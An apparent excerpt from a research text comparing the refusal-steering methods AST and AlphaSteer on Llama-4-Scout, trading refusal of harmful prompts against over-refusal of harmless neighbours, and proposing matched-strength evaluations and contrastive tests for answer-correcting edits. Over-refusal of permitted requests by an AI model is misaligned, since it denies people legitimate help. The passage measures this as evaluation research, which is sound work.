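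Llama-4-Scout, a larger model, answered 94.5% of the harmless neighbours with AST and 74.8% with AlphaSteer. But it refused only 62.5% of the harmful prompts with AST, compared with 79.7% with AlphaSteer. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), which is about correcting concept-based models, warns that low harm may only mean that a model responds weakly to a correction. It recommends measuring benefit and harm separately on identical corrections. For steering, researchers could also adjust the strengths until two methods refuse the same share of harmful prompts, and then compare how many harmless ones they refuse.

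The same approach would work for edits that correct answers. For each error, a researcher could write rewordings with the same correct answer and close variants with a different one. In Yuan and Vlachos's task, "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice" but entails "Bob is married to Alice". An edit that corrects the first answer by always pushing towards "contradiction" is likely to get the second wrong.
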